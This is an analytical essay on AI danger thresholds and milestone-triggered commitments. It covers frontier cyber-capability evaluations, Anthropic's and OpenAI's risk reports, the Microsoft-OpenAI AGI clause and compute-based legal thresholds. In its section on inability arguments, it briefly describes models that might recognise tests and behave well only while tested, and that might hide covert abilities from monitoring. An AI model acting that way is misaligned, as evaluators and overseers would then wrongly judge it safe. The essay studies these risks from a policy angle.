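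Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, published in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished exploiting software flaws from discovering them, two abilities that the debate had tended to merge. Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, meaning turning a known weakness into a working attack. It was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better in practice at discovering flaws.

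A summary of the review on the site jc-aiwiki attributes the doubt to spending on the search, which rose sharply during Anthropic's initiative along with reports of new flaws. A weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Comparing models would therefore require correcting for the spending, but anyone assessing danger should ask how much of that budget an attacker could match, because whatever attackers can afford is part of the threat.

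The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Tom Quinn reported for the site Digit that the Institute could not determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. This gap matters because many of the most valuable targets are well defended.

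The evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance in one ability but leaves the overall danger uncertain. The skeptics' point about GPT-5.5 deserves some weight, since a model that made catastrophe easy for everyone would probably have caused one. But a few quiet months are weak evidence about rare events, just as one safe drive across the country is weak evidence about the risk of a fatal crash. Anthropic's restrictions make the record even harder to interpret. If Mythos does no harm while only selected organizations can use it, the restrictions may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

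### When a test stops ruling anything out

Easy tests are useful while models still fail them. If a model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous task, it probably can't guide anyone through it, and the developer can stop testing there. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, and a high score could come from a harmless model or a very dangerous one.

According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, Mythos had saturated all existing tests of offensive hacking. Contest organizers can respond to saturation by writing a harder version, as ARC Prize did, and waiting for entrants to catch up, but a developer has to decide what to do with the model it already has.

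In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. It wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like." So that less would depend on this decision, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

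By November the company had changed its answer, though not because of a test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a technical report, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." In a securities filing the next day, it said it had met the threshold, citing its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The policy allows for this because it covers a doubling of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

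Declaring a threshold early gives a company time to prepare. It also makes the declaration harder for outsiders to check, because they can rerun a test but have to take a company's expectations largely on trust.

### Safety that rests on inability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't inclined to do harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it lacks the ability. The argument from inability is the simplest. Under Anthropic's policy, the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk of sabotage is only just plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for other evidence, such as monitoring and signs that the model has no tendency to deceive.

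Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combined these arguments to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. The company claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that hidden and severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed, and relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expected.

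The claim about covert abilities is an argument from inability, so it is especially vulnerable to a sudden improvement in models. Safeguards can keep working as models improve if developers keep strengthening them, but an argument from inability fails once a model gains the ability. It also depends on tests detecting the ability in time. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it thought. A model that knows it is being tested could behave well only during the test, leading evaluators to conclude wrongly that it is safe.

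Outside review is one of the better remedies, because the reviewer has no product to release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public text in line with the updated review. Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Just before the threshold, when a danger is most likely to be missed, a review therefore happens only if the trust or the company chooses to have one.

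### Acting before the answer is known

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes precautions that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other research jobs. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI was responding both to the Astra finding and to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so outsiders can't tell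 how much of the delay and expense was due to the finding.

After more tests, OpenAI concluded that the alarm had been correct. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features, and that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work.

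OpenAI kept its precaution in place for 25 days before it had an answer, which seems reasonable given that the model turned out to be Critical by the company's own standard. The case for precaution would be weaker if most such alarms were false, because people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. In the worked example, the easy test produces 440 alarms, of which 360 are false. At a cost ratio of 20, it beats the hard test only if developers act on nearly all of them. If they ignore one alarm in 20, its advantage disappears. If they ignore 30%, its total cost rises from 760 to 1,132, compared with 818 for the hard test.

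Developers can reduce this problem by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. A quick test could trigger measures that are easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring or a short delay, while the developer runs a slower, more realistic test before deciding on permanent restrictions. Anthropic's policy mentions possible earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI's August measures worked roughly this way, although the company devised many of them during the emergency.

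They could also keep a public record of alarms and whether each one proved correct. Companies announce when a model reaches a threshold, but they have less reason to report a year later that the model never had the ability. Without that record, outsiders can't estimate how often the tests raise false alarms, and a developer that wants to drop an inconvenient safeguard can claim that the test behind it was too sensitive.

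## Commitments triggered by milestones

A milestone-based commitment is a promise, contract term or rule that takes effect when somebody declares that a stated milestone has been reached. Anyone who gains from the declaration has a reason to make it early, and anyone who loses by it has a reason to dispute or delay it. An AI company takes on extra costs when it declares that its model has reached a danger threshold, while a declaration under a contract can be worth billions of dollars to the company that makes it. Robot contests deal with this by appointing judges and publishing a scoring rule before anyone competes, but commitments about AI have often lacked either the judges or the rule.

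### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to commercial partners, with Microsoft as the preferred one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the public wording of this arrangement over the next seven years. Under the arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI).

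The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter. The definition describes a very broad ability but sets no test for it. It doesn't specify what share of work counts as "most", whether the system has to beat average workers or the best ones, or whether it may cost more than the people it replaces.

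OpenAI's board had the authority to decide whether AGI had been reached, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. The company that would gain from a declaration was therefore also the judge. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this arrangement in 2019, even though the trigger was vague, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

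By 2023 AGI seemed less of a fantasy, and the companies reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison recounts that The Information reported in December 2024 on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

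This was a sensible way to divide money, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could pay it back, but it was a poor test of general ability. A very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs. If competitors sold similar systems cheaply, one that could do most jobs might earn little. The test also still required judgment, because somebody would have had to forecast whether the systems *could* generate the profits.

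In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end the revenue-sharing agreement. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last until AGI. But Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration threatened it less than before.

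The announcement didn't name the panel's members, explain who would appoint them or describe a test. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been skeptical of companies that award themselves an AGI milestone.

In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the trigger. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

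| Terms | Who decided | Test | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's board | Also able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A contractual definition, with no published test | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and access to research methods |
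| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing in the announced terms |

The panel arrangement lasted six months and apparently never had a declaration to verify, so it doesn't show how well such a panel works. The companies' final choice is more informative. With billions of dollars at stake, they preferred a date and a cap, which an accountant can check, to a milestone they would have had to argue about.

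### The automated research intern

The same week that OpenAI announced the expert panel, it also set itself the milestones of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI did not publish a test for whether it had met the goal.

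No payment depended publicly on the intern. OpenAI's reputation for meeting its own deadlines did, though, and OpenAI was the only judge.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had described an effect, faster research, while this definition concerns the kind of task a system can do. For faster research, OpenAI offered indirect measures and "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents were speeding up progress.

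The definition also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. Under a literal reading, a system "can" do a task if it has done it once.

OpenAI's evidence came from its researchers' daily work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. Software classified whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

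OpenAI also reported that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that this did not show 3.1 times as much scientific output, and that OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown. OpenAI had warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures. Press coverage omitted some of its qualifications. OpenAI wrote that fewer researchers were coming to several teams' troubleshooting office hours and that one team had stopped holding them, while Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped.

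### The November figures

Ten weeks later, OpenAI published stricter figures, which count only tasks that agents completed without human help, in a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

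These results are consistent with the September declaration, because an intern who works "under human direction" can get help. But they suggest how far the agents were from doing several days' work alone. Going from about three hours to about six cut the success rate by roughly a quarter. If every further doubling did the same, agents would complete about 20% of three-day tasks without help. That is a rough extrapolation from two points, and researchers probably choose long tasks for agents with some care.

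The averages also combine very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A human intern who was reliable at monitoring could probably learn much of the coding too, so people who hear "intern" may expect more than OpenAI's definition covers.

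OpenAI cautioned that researchers might have changed which tasks they gave to agents. For example, if half of the tasks are monitoring and half are the coding work just described, the average success rate is 52%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make monitoring 80% of the tasks, the average rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI's declaration is defensible under the company's own definition, and the company deserves credit for publishing figures that show the limits. But it published the definition together with the verdict, which weakens the declaration. The same may happen with its next goal, the automated researcher. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki plan to "define what that means" when they get there in 2028.

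### Epoch AI's test on its own work

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI staff gave six recent models tasks drawn from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

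A contract triggered by the index would have treated the two models as equivalent and would not have accounted for the faults that Epoch's staff noticed. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model judge whether a milestone has been reached.

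The test was small and Epoch's staff both set and graded the tasks, so another organization might have found a different gap. The result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about its intern, because work that reaches 65% of an employee's standard could be good for an intern.

Whether any commitment based on this test was triggered would have depended on the standard it used. No model passed as an employee, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center, so a milestone defined as "contractor level on at least one task" would have been met.

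### The 10²⁶ threshold

Lawmakers have mostly avoided such arguments by counting operations, the calculations a computer performs while training a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, uses the same number to define a frontier model. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents involving one.

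The number of computing operations used in training is an attractive trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins, and nobody can raise or lower it by practicing for a test. In the early 2020s it was also a reasonable guide to ability, since the most capable models generally used the most computing.

Developers then learned to build more capable models with less computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that applies only above that number does not cover them.

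Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate holds, the computing needed to match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations falls quickly:

**operations needed after t years = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ**

After one year, developers would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for the same ability, and after three years less than 0.5% of the original amount. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models, even though nobody has voted to relax it. The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had the same weakness, since it applied compute thresholds to any AGI work Microsoft did with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

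In robot contests, people usually erred by seeing general ability in a machine that had only passed a test. Here the ability arrives without setting off the trigger. This can happen without evasion. Kaplan attributed the low counts to progress in methods, and there is no sign that Anthropic limited its training runs to escape the law.

The gap is also narrower than it looks, because California's law applies some duties to developers rather than to single models. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue that has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework. But the duty to report on a new model depends on how many operations were used to train that model. A new developer that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would have neither duty, however capable its models were.

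Outsiders also depend on the developer when the trigger is a number of computing operations. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high. People relying on them could have wrongly believed that a trigger had been met.

### Choosing a judge

The 2019 AGI clause and the research intern milestone both left the decision to the company that would benefit from it. A better agreement names an independent judge in advance, or at least the body that will appoint one. Otherwise the parties will argue about the judge when they already know which verdict they want. The October 2025 panel was an improvement in this respect, but the announcement left the appointments open.

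It also matters who can call on the judge. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. This was reasonable in a contract where OpenAI stood to gain, because the main danger was a premature claim. For a safety duty, the danger is that a developer says nothing, so the judge or the people the duty protects should be able to start the process.

A judge would have helped least with the 10²⁶-operation threshold. An auditor with access to training records could have confirmed the count, but even a correct count was a poor guide to the models' abilities.

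### Hidden tests

A judge also needs a test that the developer can't rehearse. A panel could have tested "most economically valuable work" by sampling occupations. Suppose that after a declaration the panel draws 20 occupations at random, weighted by total pay, and requires the system to beat human workers in at least 15. A system that is better than humans at half of all work would pass about 2% of the time, and one that is better at 80% would pass about 80% of the time. The second system is about 40 times as likely to pass, a likelihood ratio similar to that of the secret course in the earlier example. OpenAI could have prepared its system for the whole economy, but a system that was good at all of that work would have the ability the contract describes.

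For the research intern, a judge could have drawn tasks at random from everything the company's researchers did that month, including the work they kept for themselves. This would have removed the effect of researchers giving agents the tasks that agents do best. Epoch's test came close, because outside developers could not train on the group's internal work. But the judge would need a budget for new tasks, because a reused test does not stay secret.

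Hidden tests can't repair a compute threshold, because the count has nothing to rehearse. They can only supplement it.

### Several indicators

Comparing two indicators can reveal an error in one of them, as it did with the benchmark index and the hand-graded work for Fable and Astra. But a contract that uses several indicators has to specify how to combine them.

Suppose two indicators each miss a real milestone 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

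| Rule | Missed milestones | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 30% | 10% |
| Either indicator is enough | 9% | 19% |
| Both indicators must agree | 51% | 1% |

A company that would have to give up billions of dollars after a false declaration should insist that both indicators be met. A safety duty should usually apply if either one is met, since a missed danger tends to do more harm than an unnecessary precaution. Real indicators often fail together, so the second one is less useful than these figures suggest.

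Existing laws use both approaches. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. This spares small companies but makes it more likely that a capable model is not covered. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the European Commission designate other models on grounds such as benchmark results and number of users. The Commission could therefore cover a very capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

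### Stating the purpose

Holson reserved the right to reject entries that went against the spirit of his robot challenge. An agreement can include a similar clause instructing its judge to interpret the trigger in light of its purpose. Pachocki originally wanted the research intern to speed up research, and such a clause might have protected that aim from a definition that covered only tasks.

Applying the spirit of an agreement works only if its purpose is in writing. The purpose of the AGI clause could have been to keep AGI out of an ordinary commercial license because it was too important, or to ensure that investors first got their money back. The 2019 definition fits the first purpose, and the reported profit test fits the second. A judge asked to apply the spirit of the agreement would have had to guess which was intended.

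In law, the same approach would let a regulator apply reporting duties to a model that advances the frontier with less computing power. It is better suited to duties to report or allow inspection than to heavy penalties, because companies should be able to know beforehand what they can be fined for.

### Review dates and smaller steps

The AGI definition was six years old when the companies added a panel, and they rewrote the surrounding terms at least three times. Commercial partners can renegotiate whenever they both want to, but a law or a public promise needs a date on which somebody must check the trigger. Under California's act, a state department is to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them. At Ho and colleagues' rate, each year of delay lets models with about six times as much effective computing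 stay under the threshold. Lowering the computing threshold automatically would avoid the delay, but it would eventually cover university laboratories as well, so a legislature would probably want to combine it with a test of size or ability.

The most useful deadline for OpenAI's automated researcher would be one for publishing its definition. If the company published its test a year before March 2028, outsiders could object to the test before anyone knew whether the system would pass.

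Dividing a commitment into steps reduces the reward for influencing a single verdict:

**value of influence = money that depends on the verdict × change in the probability of winning it**

In a hypothetical contract where $10 billion depends on one declaration, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth spending up to $100 million on lawyers, consultants and carefully chosen demonstrations. If the same money is split across five separate steps of $2 billion each, a one-point gain on any step is worth only $20 million. The October 2025 terms resembled the single large step, since one verification would have ended the revenue sharing outright.

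A series of increasingly difficult milestones would also have described the research intern better than a label. OpenAI could have announced beforehand that it would report when agents completed half of all two-hour tasks unaided, then half of all day-long tasks, and so on. A modest compute threshold could trigger a short report and a test for dangerous abilities, and any heavier duties would depend on the test results.

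### Does discretion weaken a commitment?

Independent panels, written purposes and mixed indicators all leave room for judgment. Critics can fairly object that a commitment is worth less if people can argue about whether it applies. The party that owes a duty will usually know more than the judge and can pay for more experts. A fixed number is predictable, and anyone with the records can see when a company has broken the rule. The AGI clause supports this objection. It relied on judgment from the beginning, and the two companies, which had excellent lawyers, eventually replaced it with dates and a payment cap.

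But a fixed number still depends on the judgment of the people who choose it, at the time they choose it. Whoever picked 10²⁶ was forecasting how much computing a dangerous model would need. That forecast became outdated, and the rule gave nobody the power to correct it. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with a date because they mostly needed to divide revenue, but a date can't replace a safety trigger because nobody knows when a dangerous ability will arrive.

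Discretion is also less of a problem when it works in only one direction. A law could impose duties on every model above a fixed number and let an independent judge add models below it, but not exempt models above it. The developer could then lobby only against extra duties, not the basic ones. The judge should have to give reasons in public and decide by a deadline. If the deadline passes without a decision, temporary safeguards should stay in place for a safety duty, and the existing terms should continue for a payment.

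This would leave a developer below the threshold uncertain which duties would apply to its next model. Advance rulings and a notice period would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Companies that find it intolerable could volunteer for the duties from the start, which would be a small burden if the first step were only a report and a test.
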